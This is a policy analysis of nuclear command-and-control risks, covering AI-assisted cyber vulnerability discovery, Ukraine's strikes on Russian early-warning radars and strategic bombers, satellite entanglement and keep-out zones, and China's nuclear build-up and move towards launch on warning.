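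AI is good at finding flaws when it can read a program's code or try many inputs and see what happens. An outside attacker can do both with commercial software, which anyone can buy. With isolated NC3 software, the attacker probably has no copy and may get only a few attempts, each of which could alert the owner. AI's success against ordinary networks is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do against nuclear command.

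The owner of an isolated system has its code, manuals and test equipment, and can let an AI model search for flaws for months without anyone noticing. So in principle, AI should help the system's defenders more than its attackers. Scharre and Depp report that AI for NC3 cybersecurity is moving ahead while other nuclear uses lag, which suggests that the Pentagon sees this advantage too.

Finding a flaw helps the owner only if someone can fix it. A company may send out a software update within days, but engineers who change a nuclear system have to retest it and show that the repair has not created a new fault. They may also need to visit equipment in silos and aircraft. Few people may still understand the code in the oldest systems. The NNSA also cannot use AI to check factory machines it has not yet listed.

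If AI made each component ten times as likely to have a flaw that an intruder could exploit, NC3 would move from the first row of the table to the second. If the owner's AI then helped remove nine-tenths of those flaws, NC3 would move back. Exposure could still rise for a while, even if defenders eventually gain more, because attackers' tools may improve in months while the owner's repairs may take years.

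Using commercial parts reduces the defenders' advantage. Most of the new components in the B-52 engine programme are modified commercial products, and the new radar is an existing design that some fighter aircraft already use. This saves development time, and many customers may find flaws that a single customer would miss. But an attacker can obtain similar equipment and use AI to study it in private. In the SharePoint breach, a flaw in a common product similarly exposed a nuclear agency along with many ordinary organisations.

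A defensive AI tool is also a new component with its own suppliers and updates, and it needs access to much of the network it protects. If it monitored all four routes in the example above, it would be the kind of shared component that makes complete failure more likely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that AI is already entering nuclear systems before governments have the security frameworks to manage it. Engineers could reduce the danger by running the tool on copies of the software, but it would then miss an intruder already in the live system.

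### When spying looks like an attack

An intruder needs much the same access to read a system as to disable it. A government that finds foreign software in its command network can see what the software has done, but not what its owner intends. The intruder may only want to know whether the other side is preparing to launch, which could even be reassuring. The victim might treat the discovery as ordinary espionage in a quiet year, but during a crisis it would have more reason to fear that the intruder was about to cut off communication with its forces before a strike.

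The KA-SAT attack disabled modems on the morning of an invasion, so an officer who suddenly lost contact with part of a nuclear force might reasonably suspect that an attack had begun. But links also fail because of faulty parts, bad weather and botched updates. Viasat and Skylogic spent hours working out what was happening to their network, far longer than a president would have.

Even an intrusion that does no damage can weaken leaders' trust in their controls, and the two requirements of nuclear command would then call for conflicting responses. If leaders feared that genuine orders might not get through, they could authorize commanders to act without orders, or decide to fire early while the links still worked. If they feared false orders, they would want more codes and checks, which would slow down a genuine order. They would probably not know what the intruder could do, so they might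 fear both at once.

The repairs can also cause alarm. Engineers may have to disconnect a suspect system to examine it, which removes a backup when it may be most needed. The government might send up airborne command posts to compensate. This could look like preparation for war to an opponent that knew nothing of the intrusion, or that had planted the software only to listen.

The intruder also has a dangerous incentive to use its access early in a conflict. A state cannot easily use secret access to deter an opponent, because revealing it would allow the opponent to remove it, and the next software update may remove it anyway. But the intruder cannot fully test an attack on a live command system without exposing itself, so relying on one for a disarming first strike would be reckless. A leader who believed confident briefings from a cyber unit might not realize this.

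Some intrusions into nuclear systems could be unintentional. A state might attack a military data network to slow down conventional forces and find that nuclear units used it too, as can happen when it bombs a shared radar. The wider CJADC2 becomes, the harder it will be for an opponent to tell which parts are safe to attack. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the Air Force warned that adversaries' advances in cyber, space and conventional weapons make "sudden and unpredictable strategic shifts" more likely. It cited this as a reason to modernise the nuclear forces, including their command system, but modernisation will reduce the danger only if the new links do not create the same confusion.

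The most useful protection may be a simple backup that shares no software, supplier or network with the rest of the system and is tested often by crews. It would need to carry very little data, because an Emergency Action Message is short. Leaders who knew it worked would have less reason to fire before engineers found out what was wrong, though the backup would not keep intruders out of the other routes.

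## Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers, and the problem of shared systems

Between April 2024 and June 2025, Ukraine attacked radars that warn Russia of incoming nuclear missiles and bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia was using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, and Ukraine said the radars were also helping Russia's war effort. The sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces is called entanglement. Analysts have long feared that an attack on shared equipment could start a nuclear war, even if the attacker only meant to win a conventional one. The Ukrainian attacks are among the few real tests of that fear.

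### The radar attacks of 2024

The first reported target was Container, an over-the-horizon radar that detects aircraft and missiles. It is at Kovylkino, about 580 km from the Ukrainian border. UNN's *Ukraine may have crossed Putin's nuclear red line* relays reports of two drone attacks there in April 2024. Ukrainian media said the first damaged a command post building.

In May, Ukraine attacked two Russian sites that have Voronezh radars, which can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away. It attacked Armavir, near the Black Sea, on 22 or 23 May, and Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-controlled territory, on 26 May. Satellite images published by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL showed serious damage to the buildings that house Armavir's two radars. According to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024), the images confirmed damage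 to at least one radar at Armavir, but at Orsk they showed only signs of fire around the site.

A Ukrainian official quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024) said the strikes were meant to stop Russia tracking Ukrainian forces in the south. An American official said the sites had not supported Russia's war. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calculated that, because the Earth curves, the Armavir radar could detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only in a narrow sector that includes Crimea, and drones or aircraft only in unlikely circumstances. The Orsk radar covers the Middle East and western China. When asked why Ukraine had aimed at it, the Ukrainian official said Russia had "switched all of its capabilities for war against Ukraine".

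Ukraine may still have thought the Armavir radar was worth attacking. The United States had recently given Ukraine ATACMS ballistic missiles with a range of 300 km, and Ukraine had begun firing them at Crimea. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) suggests that Ukraine may have wanted to blind the radar before firing more, but notes that the missiles already seemed to be getting through.

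Russia said little in public. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that the United States had known about the attacks or even directed them. On 3 June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to prevent the attacks.

### The bomber attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The operation, known as Spider Web, took a year and a half to prepare. Operatives launched the drones remotely over Russia's mobile phone network, according to Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. The targets were Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the far north, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds a fifth base, Ukrainka, where the attack failed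 because the munitions exploded on the way.

The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft. Wilk and Żochowski (2025), in *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation*, report that its list included an A-50 early-warning aircraft and, a day later, Tu-160 bombers, Russia's newest. President Zelensky claimed that the operation had damaged or destroyed 34% of the bombers that carry Russia's strategic cruise missiles, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*

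Outside counts are lower. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025), which draws on foreign officials and image analysis, found no evidence that Ukraine had destroyed any Tu-160s. Ukrinform's *Operation Spiderweb* cites RFE/RL's count from video and satellite images, and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* gives one total from video and another from satellite images.

| Who counted | Aircraft |
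|---|---|
| Ukrainian security service | 41 hit |
| Ukrainian government sources, later | At least 13 destroyed |
| US officials | Around 10 destroyed |
| RFE/RL, in Ukrinform | At least 11 bombers destroyed |
| Liang | 7 Tu-95MS bombers, 4 Tu-22M3 bombers and 1 cargo aircraft destroyed |
| The Insider | 15 destroyed in satellite images, up to 23 in drone footage |

Some of the gap comes from counting damaged aircraft as well as destroyed ones. If 41 aircraft were 34% of the fleet, the fleet had about 120, and 11 destroyed bombers would be about 9% of it. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated in May, with "significant uncertainty", that Russia had 52 of the long-range Tu-95MS, so seven losses would be about 13% of that type. Grosswald's *The Deep Rear Is Dead*, a weaker source than the others, says the Russian defence ministry acknowledged "multiple aircraft fires" at Olenya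 and Belaya.

Satellite images helped outsiders check the damage. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* describes how an analyst identified wrecked bombers in radar images from the American company Umbra. Ukraine may also have used satellite images to choose its targets. That would have been far easier than tracking mobile launchers, because large bombers parked in the open at known bases are easy to spot.

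The role of AI is less clear. Euromaidan Press calls the drones AI-powered, and Wan (2026) writes in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* that AI was used to train them. Janes describes them as first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Software might have helped recognise the aircraft or kept a drone on course when its link failed, but these accounts don't establish how much of the guidance it did. Grosswald therefore overstates the evidence in calling the attack the first confirmed use of an AI-targeted swarm.

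After the attack, some Russian experts suggested a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but Wan found no such clamour among officials. Russia moved its bombers to other bases. A Ukrainian air force spokesman quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run* said Russia was moving them again in November 2026, and that they could return to European Russia within half a day to prepare another attack.

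Ukraine has continued to attack Russian bombers. The SBU said its drones flew 800 km to destroy a Tu-95 at the Engels base (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Ukraine Says SBU Destroyed Tu-95 Bomber 800 km Inside Russia*). The Lithuanian news site 15min reports that Russian crews used only 24 of the 55 pre-war Tu-95MS bombers in October 2026 (*Rusija neteko pusės strateginių bombonešių Tu-95MS*). Some of those that did not fly may be under repair, although the site says in its headline that Russia has lost half of the bombers.

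### Acton's argument

During the Cold War, analysts already worried that conventional attacks could make a state fear for its nuclear forces and use them before it lost them. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, applies this to satellites, radars and command links, including those far from the fighting. The argument has three premises:

1. Shared systems are useful targets in a conventional war, because they help the enemy to fight.
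2. Attacking them also weakens the enemy's nuclear warning or command.
3. The enemy may therefore mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike.

Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gives several reasons why the danger is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons can reach more of this equipment. The American nuclear command system increasingly relies on equipment that conventional forces also use, and the Russian and Chinese systems probably do too. The United States also removed some of its backups after the Cold War to save money. All three countries plan to attack an opponent's command systems in a conventional war.

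The victim might escalate because it fears losing its nuclear weapons unless it fires them soon, or because it wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. The United States might also worry that it was losing its chance to limit the damage from a nuclear war, for example by destroying enemy missiles before launch. Acton doesn't think such an operation would work against Russia or China, but American leaders might overestimate its chances and escalate to keep the option open.

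### How useful the targets were

The bombers were useful targets because Russia was using them to launch cruise missiles at Ukraine, but they differ slightly from the case Acton studied. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement*, a collection with Russian and Chinese contributors, treats weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads as one form of entanglement and threats to nuclear command systems as another.

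The radars fit the first premise less well. Acton thinks that hitting Armavir brought Ukraine only a modest benefit and that hitting Orsk would have brought no direct military benefit, yet Ukraine attacked both. The problem is therefore wider than the argument requires, because a country fighting for its survival may attack a nuclear warning system that its enemy is hardly using in the war.

### How much the attacks weakened Russia

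Acton judges that the radar attacks probably did little harm to Russia's warning system as a whole, which has some redundancy. The harm was greater in the direction the damaged radar covered. If no other radar covered the same area, officers could not have used radar to disprove a false satellite alarm like the one in 1983.

Russia also had to consider what Ukraine might attack next. Acton argues that the world should want Russia's warning system to be reliable, and Russia to trust it, because a government that fears a surprise attack is more likely to launch on a false alarm. Damaging one radar can undermine that trust by showing that the others are within reach.

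Wan's claim that Spider Web "effectively undermined" Russia's nuclear forces seems too strong. Russia keeps most of its long-range nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, and bombers parked in the open were never a dependable part of its second-strike capability. The gradual losses since then matter more, but they mainly affect Russia's conventional missile attacks.

### Why Russia's restraint is weak evidence

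There is no public evidence that Russia took any of these attacks as the start of a nuclear strike. But the attacks are only a weak test of that part of Acton's argument, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. To misread the attack on Armavir, Russian leaders would have had to believe that Washington was behind it and was also about to attack. They may have been ready to believe that Washington was behind it, since Dmitri Alperovitch, a security analyst, sees in Moscow "an erroneous conviction that Ukraine's targeting is directed by Washington". But nothing else made public looked like preparation for an American strike.

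Both beliefs would be much easier to form in a war between the United States and Russia. The United States has thousands of nuclear weapons, and Russia might lose radars, satellites and command links on the same night.

There have also been too few attacks to measure a low risk. Suppose that the two attacks on Kovylkino and those on Armavir, Orsk and the bomber bases each had the same chance of leading to nuclear use, independent of the others.

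| Chance of nuclear use after each attack | Chance of no nuclear use after all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 1% | 95% |

Russia's restraint is strong evidence that such attacks do not usually lead to nuclear war, but it does not show whether the risk is 1% or 5%. Even a 1% risk would be alarming for an attack with little military value. Acton warned in June 2024 that the attacks were dangerous even if nothing came of them. He thought a nuclear response was unlikely because it would be so disproportionate. He was more worried that Russia would increase its nuclear threats or raise the alert level of its forces to deter further attacks, and outsiders might not detect a change in alert level.

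Russia changed its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The doctrine now allows nuclear use against aggression by a non-nuclear state that has a nuclear-armed state's support, which is how Russia sees Ukraine. Wan says the aim was to deter NATO and the West in general, so the radar attacks were at most part of the reason. Russia's earlier doctrine already allowed a nuclear response to conventional attacks on its nuclear command system.

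Neither version deterred Ukraine. Stanford FSI finds it most significant that Spider Web could happen at all after such threats. The threats may now look empty, which creates a new risk. Other countries may discount similar warnings, and Russia may feel it has to react more strongly next time to make them credible again. Starchak (2025), writing for Carnegie, adds that without working arms control, it may be hard to predict how Russia's nuclear forces will develop.

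### Attacks on satellites

No state is known to have destroyed another's missile-warning satellite, so there is no comparable test in space. The benefit of attacking one would depend partly on the attacker's own weapons. Acton points out that these satellites would probably be the best way to detect the launch of boost-glide weapons, which a rocket carries up before they glide to their target at very high speed. If the United States deployed conventionally armed versions, Russian warning satellites would gain a role in conventional war, and the United States would have a new reason to attack them.

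An attacker can also disrupt satellite communications from the ground, by hacking the network, as the Viasat case showed, or by hitting buildings that support it. PBS News' *Ukraine's latest long-range strikes on Russia hit a major natural gas plant* reports that Ukraine has also struck Russian satellite communications centres. If one of these centres also served nuclear forces, Russia might lose some of its links to them.

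The United States has relied on a small number of large, expensive satellites for missile warning and nuclear communications. It is now moving towards constellations of many smaller satellites, which are harder to destroy. An attacker with ten anti-satellite missiles, each with an 80% chance of hitting, could fire two at each of five large satellites and have about an 82% chance of destroying all five. If it fired the same ten at a constellation of 200, it would destroy eight on average, or 4%. The loss may barely affect coverage, and the owner can replace small satellites more quickly.

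Having many satellites gives much less protection against a nuclear explosion in space. According to a report quoted by SpaceNews, a high-altitude explosion could make most satellites in low orbit fail within weeks to months unless they were specifically hardened. They would fail too slowly to blind a warning system in the minutes before a first strike, but their loss could cripple communications later in a war. The explosion would probably ruin many of the attacker's own satellites too.

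US Space Command has invited commercial satellite operators to classified war games about the threat, according to SatNews (2026). Spreading satellites across several orbits should help. The Space Force is developing a ten-satellite missile-warning constellation in medium orbit, according to a news digest from The Aerospace Corporation. But the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, fears that the shift to large constellations may not give enough priority to the needs of nuclear command.

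### Which satellites are nuclear?

Large constellations also make it harder to tell which satellites serve nuclear forces. Shabbir (2026) uses the term "hybrid NC3" for systems that serve both nuclear forces and other users, in an April opinion article titled *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*. GPS guides drivers and times bank transactions, but it also supports nuclear targeting. China's BeiDou and Russia's GLONASS navigation satellites also serve both civilians and the military. American satellites built to detect missile launches now also spot wildfires and volcanoes.

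Shabbir argues that an attack on satellites like these could look like the first stage of a nuclear strike, because it might blind early warning and cut command links. Shabbir also calls hybrid NC3 "far advanced", which is fair for navigation and some sensors. But the article gives no example of a commercial satellite carrying nuclear orders, and a military satellite that also detects wildfires does not make nuclear command depend on civilians.

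A large constellation can make a misunderstanding more likely. Suppose 15 of 300 satellites carry equipment for nuclear warning, and an attacker that cannot tell them apart destroys 20 at random to disrupt conventional communications. The chance that it hits at least one of the 15 is about 65%, although on average it destroys only one. The owner keeps nearly all its nuclear warning but sees that the system has been attacked. Having many satellites therefore reduces the damage an attack does but makes it harder for an attacker to avoid nuclear systems.

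SIPRI researchers have studied how states might interpret such an attack. In *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus*, Raju and Wan (2024) say part of the danger arises because governments don't make clear which actions in space could bring nuclear retaliation. Crowded orbits, commercial operators and the use of AI in space systems make this even less clear. SIPRI's *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space* (2025) therefore proposes criteria for judging how escalatory an action would seem.

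Wan gives the example of a satellite that manoeuvres without notice near another that has both nuclear and conventional uses. With no agreed standard, the two owners may disagree about how threatening this is, and so may allies or ministries within one government. Members of NATO and the European Union see Russia as the main threat but differ widely over how serious it is, according to another SIPRI paper.

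### Separating the systems

The most direct remedy is to give nuclear forces their own satellites, radars and links, so that an enemy could attack conventional systems without damaging nuclear ones. This would be expensive, and nuclear forces would lose the backup that shared equipment provides. Some equipment is also hard to separate, because a radar that detects nuclear missiles will also detect conventional ones on the same path.

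Countries have reasons for sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces. According to NSI (2021), an American research company, nuclear and conventional systems were already located together during the Cold War for various reasons. If Russia reserved its Tu-95 bombers for nuclear war, it would lose its main means of launching long-range conventional missiles from the air.

Separation also works only if the enemy wants to avoid nuclear systems and believes what it is told about which systems are nuclear. A purely nuclear satellite would be an obvious target for a state planning a first strike. The attack on Orsk is also discouraging, because Ukraine attacked that radar even though it was already effectively separate from the war. Separation would still make accidental attacks on nuclear systems less likely in a war between nuclear powers, so it makes most sense for the few links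 that must survive.

### Keep-out zones

States could also agree to keep their satellites a certain distance from one another's most important ones. This would be easiest in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where satellites stay above the same point on the equator and move slowly relative to their neighbours. If each protected satellite had a zone with a radius of 100 km, another satellite approaching at 10 metres per second would take almost three hours to get from the edge to the centre, which would give the owner time to ask questions or move its satellite. The orbit is about 265,000 km around, so a few dozen such zones would take up little of it.

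Satellites in low orbit cross one another's paths at around 10 km per second. An intruder would cover the same 100 km in ten seconds, and satellites would constantly pass through the zones in normal operation. Keep-out zones are therefore least practical in low orbit, where the large constellations are.

The zones would not stop jamming, hacking or missiles fired from the ground either. Drawing a zone around a satellite reveals to an enemy that the satellite matters, and an accidental intrusion during a crisis might look like an attack. The zones would still give states an agreed standard for the kind of manoeuvre Wan describes.

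Acton suggests a related agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude. It would help protect the most important shared satellites, which are mostly in geostationary orbit or in elliptical orbits that take them far from Earth. Countries could detect a violation more easily than preparations for a cyberattack. But weapons that already work would remain, and a country might use an untested one in a war.

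### Promises not to attack

A third option is for states to declare some targets off limits. Alperovitch thinks these should include nuclear command and early-warning sites, and Shabbir wants the United Nations to develop a similar norm for commercial satellites linked to military command. Shabbir also wants governments to formally classify satellites used in NC3 as strategic infrastructure, whoever owns them. This classification would make the limits clearer, but it could also make the loss of many ordinary satellites a nuclear matter.

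The main objection to banning attacks on nuclear systems is that a state could protect useful conventional weapons by calling them nuclear. If nuclear-capable bombers had been off limits, Russia could have kept using its Tu-95s against Ukraine without having to defend them. Few countries under attack would accept such a rule. A ban limited to early-warning radars and satellites would be fairer, since a country would usually give up less by not striking them.

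Refraining from strikes on Russian command systems could still deprive NATO of time to bring in reinforcements. NATO has few forces in the Baltic states, and Acton expects that in a war with Russia the United States would probably strike deep inside Russian territory, including at command systems, to gain that time. Stationing more troops in the Baltic states beforehand would reduce the need for such strikes, but Russia would see that as a provocation.

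States can also declare a limit by making threats. In 2018 the United States said it might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on its nuclear warning or command systems. Acton calls this threat disproportionate and likely to be dismissed as bluster, and thinks less aggressive language might do more good. Russia had made similar threats, but Ukraine still struck its radar at Armavir.

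Acton thinks the most promising measures for now are those each country can take on its own. A senior official could check war plans and equipment purchases for attacks that an opponent might misread, and could remind leaders in a crisis that an attack on a shared satellite may have a conventional purpose. This would cost little and require no agreement with Moscow or Beijing. But it would not give Washington control over an ally or partner. Ukraine called off planned attacks on Moscow in 2023 after American officials asked it to, but it reportedly did not tell the United States about Spider Web in advance.

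## China's larger arsenal and its move towards launch on warning

A state that thinks an enemy could find and destroy its nuclear weapons may build more of them, hide them better or prepare to fire them sooner. China appears to be doing all three. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, mostly for missiles that could not reach the American mainland. By January 2026 it had about 620, and its arsenal was growing faster than any other country's.

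### What China has built

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, estimate how China divides its warheads among its launchers.

| Weapon | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuelled missiles in silos (DF-31B) | 320 | 150 |
| Liquid-fuelled missiles in silos (DF-5) | 23 | 71 |
| Mobile intercontinental missiles (DF-31A/AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 |
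| Mobile regional missiles (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
| Missiles on six submarines (JL-3) | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for missiles not yet in service | – | 19 |

China has 475 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, compared with 400 for the United States and 324 for Russia. But China has far fewer warheads than the United States, which has a stockpile of about 3,700, or Russia, which has about 4,400.

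The biggest change is the 320 silos in three northern desert fields, which outside researchers revealed in 2021. Only the Chinese government, and perhaps the American, knows how many contain missiles. The US Defense Department's latest annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, put the number at more than 100. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, could not confirm this from commercial satellite images, but notes that the Pentagon may have evidence from intercepted signals or human sources. SIPRI said in a press release that China had loaded "hundreds", but its yearbook chapter gives only the Pentagon's figure, which is the safer one.

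The Pentagon expects China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would require 75 to 95 new ones a year. SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025, and the Pentagon reported slower production in 2024. These estimates are crude because analysts infer many of the warheads from the number of launchers. Korda thinks that China will probably need more plutonium to keep expanding its arsenal, and that the first of two new reactors that could supply it may already be running. Zhang thinks the supply of such material constrains China less than analysts often assume.

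All six of China's missile submarines now carry the JL-3, which has a range of more than 10,000 km. On 6 July 2026 China fired what was probably the older JL-2 more than 7,200 km into the Pacific. A missile with that range, fired from waters near China, can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. The JL-3's longer range lets the submarines threaten more of the United States without leaving the waters where China can protect them.

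### What is known about launch on warning

The Pentagon has said since 2022 that China is working towards "early warning counterstrike", which closely resembles launch on warning. The best evidence is China's equipment, which according to the Pentagon includes at least three early-warning satellites that can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert, so China seems to be copying the American and Russian practice of requiring two kinds of sensor. Russia has been helping with the warning system, and President Putin named this as an area of cooperation in 2019, according to a policy brief from the Transatlantic Leadership Network (2026).

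Chinese missile units also practise firing before an enemy's missiles can reach them. In December 2024 they launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. This shows that China wants the option of launching on warning, but not that its leaders have decided to use it.

China can probably launch only a small part of its arsenal on warning today, because a missile must already carry a warhead to be fired in the minutes before an attack lands. For decades China stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda think that perhaps 34 of the 620 are now on missiles, partly because American officials have said privately that submarines on patrol may carry them. They attach "considerable uncertainty" to this figure, and there is no public evidence that any missile in the new silos has a warhead. China could fit more warheads during a crisis,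 but American intelligence might notice.

Even with the warheads fitted, China's leaders would have little time. If Chinese satellites reported a submarine-launched missile as quickly as an intercontinental one, the leaders would have only about ten of the 14 minutes in Li's scenario to confirm the warning, decide and launch.

In *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, a paper for the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, Cheng (2025) judges that China is probably adopting early warning counterstrike. The danger of a false alarm would depend largely on how thoroughly officers had to verify a warning and whether anyone below the top leadership could order a launch, and both remain unclear.

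In a November 2025 white paper, China repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning is compatible with that promise if the enemy has fired, but if the warning is false, China would unknowingly break its promise.

### What larger numbers can and cannot do

If each launcher again has a 5% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, at least one of 20 survives about 64% of the time. With 300 launchers, at least one is almost certain to survive, and 15 survive on average.

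The launchers' chances of survival are not independent if the attacker has one tracking system that finds them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a system exists and works. It would find 300 launchers as readily as 20, so the chance that any survive cannot exceed 90%, however many the country builds. Missile defence also weakens the deterrent by stopping missiles that survived the attack. The last column of the table assumes that there is no such tracking system, that each surviving launcher fires one warhead, and that a defence has a 90% chance of stopping each warhead.

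| Launchers | At least one survives | The same, with a 10% chance of a system that finds them all | At least one warhead gets past the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 58% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 89% | 39% |
| 300 | over 99.99% | 90% | 78% |

All these probabilities are invented, but they show that extra launchers help a lot against missile defence and ordinary bad luck, and much less against a single system that could find them all. To get past the 90% limit, a country needs weapons the system cannot track, such as submarines in deep water, or it has to fire before the attack lands.

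### How far fear of being disarmed explains the build-up

Zhang, who uses Chinese-language sources that Western scholars seldom cite, argues that China has always sized its arsenal to deter whichever country its leaders see as the main threat. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China's leaders judged that it could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building weapons and producing material for them. Few of its missiles could reach the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 China's leaders began to treat the United States as the main threat, and they decided the size of the new force during President Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. Zhang concludes that the strongest motive for the expansion was concern that Chinese weapons might not survive an American attack or get past missile defences.

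Fear that its missiles could be found was already part of China's thinking in 2007. That year, Li described how China protected its 20 or so fixed missiles by keeping their number secret, so that the United States could not be sure it had counted them all. Li thought that better American intelligence was weakening this protection and that China would need mobile missiles to compensate.

The new silos fit this explanation less well, because anyone with access to satellite images can find them. If China had worried mainly about detection, it would probably have spent the money on mobile launchers and submarines. Silos make more sense for a country that expects an enemy to find its missiles and wants them too numerous to destroy, or ready to launch before they are hit.

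The silos do use up an attacker's warheads. Sending two at each of the 320 silos would take 640, nearly half of the roughly 1,370 that the United States keeps on its long-range missiles. At Li's rate of eight warheads for each mobile launcher moving at 40 km/h, attacking China's current 132 launchers would take another 1,056, even if the attacker had located them all. Attacking both the silos and the launchers would take about 1,700 warheads, more than the United States has on its missiles. The United States could make up the difference by loading some of its reserve warheads, and it would need far fewer warheads if the launchers were parked.

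The dates also mean that today's AI and satellite tracking systems cannot have started China's build-up. China settled its scale in 2015–16, long before the United States had hundreds of small reconnaissance satellites in orbit. Chinese planners may have expected something like them, though, since Li was already studying an American plan for tracking radars in 2007.

Missile defence would give China a reason to expand its arsenal even if nobody could find its launchers. The United States is planning a much larger system, Golden Dome, estimated to cost $1.2 trillion. Cheng notes that Washington sees its defences as a response to threats in general, while Beijing sees them as aimed at China. Conventional precision weapons are also a problem for China, because if American conventional missiles began destroying its nuclear ones, its leaders would have to break their promise not to use nuclear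 weapons first or risk losing more of the force.

Preparation for a regional war explains some of China's weapons better than fear of a disarming strike does. The DF-26 missiles and the bombers, which carry about a fifth of China's warheads, have ranges of roughly 3,000 km. They cannot hit the American mainland from China, but they could threaten American bases in a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon thinks both would be well suited to delivering a small warhead of less than 10 kilotons. Cheng cites David Logan and Phillip Saunders, who think China wants to be able to retaliate against the United States and to have more options in a war over Taiwan, including a way to deter limited nuclear use.

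The desire for great-power status is harder to test as an explanation. Logan and Saunders suggest that China might eventually seek as many weapons as the United States if its leaders decided that a great power needed them. China's restraint so far counts against this explanation. In the early 1980s China had the technology to put several warheads on one missile, but it did not do so until 2014, and it seems to have put only one on each missile in the new silos. Tong Zhao, another specialist Cheng cites, gives more weight to domestic politics. Zhao thinks Xi's circle has become more secretive and more dependent on loyalty, which has stifled debate and made rapid expansion easier.

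The white paper says China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security", but Beijing does not say what that level is, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Cheng warns that published military writing may not reflect what the leaders think, and that even Chinese officials may not know Xi's reasons. On balance, fear of being disarmed seems to best explain the intercontinental missiles, but it explains the regional ones much less well. Detection is one part of that fear.

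### Choosing a response to exposure

Building more weapons can make a crisis safer, because leaders who expect many of them to survive an attack can wait before launching. It also tends to intensify arms races. According to SIPRI, supporters of nuclear weapons in the United States cite China's build-up as a reason to put more warheads on American missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. India is also developing missiles that can reach all of China.

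The risk in a crisis also depends on how many warheads each missile carries. An attacker that needs two warheads to destroy a silo missile carrying one uses more warheads than it destroys. If the missile carries ten, the attacker destroys far more than it uses, so the owner has a strong reason to fire early. China's single-warhead silo missiles are therefore less dangerous in a crisis than the same number of warheads in fewer silos.

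Better hiding gives the enemy less to aim at and does not require leaders to act quickly, provided the weapons are already hidden when the crisis begins. However, it also makes rivals suspicious. China's secrecy helps protect its arsenal, but Cheng finds that it has also led some American officials to assume the worst about Chinese plans. Those officials may then ask for more weapons, or for better sensors that would make hiding harder.

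A country that can launch on warning doesn't need extra warheads or better hiding places to deter a first strike. If an attacker believes the country will launch in time, it has little to gain from striking silos that will be empty when its missiles arrive. This could slow an arms race. But the country has to keep warheads on its missiles, and its leaders have only minutes to recognise a false alarm. China's early-warning satellites are also fairly new, as the Soviet ones were when sunlight triggered a false missile alarm in 1983. Launch on warning would also make an attack on China's satellites in a conventional war much more alarming, since China would lose its chance to fire in time.

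A government that fears losing its leaders or its communications can delegate to commanders the authority to launch without a fresh order. This makes a strike on the capital less attractive, but it increases the risk that a commander will misread events or act alone. An enemy that does not know about the arrangement may also attack the command system, believing that nobody could then respond. China has given no sign of having delegated this authority. Xi has removed dozens of senior officers in an anti-corruption campaign that extends to the missile force, where investigators found silo lids that did not work properly. A leader with so little confidence in his commanders seems unlikely to let them start a nuclear war, though fear of a sudden attack might change his mind.

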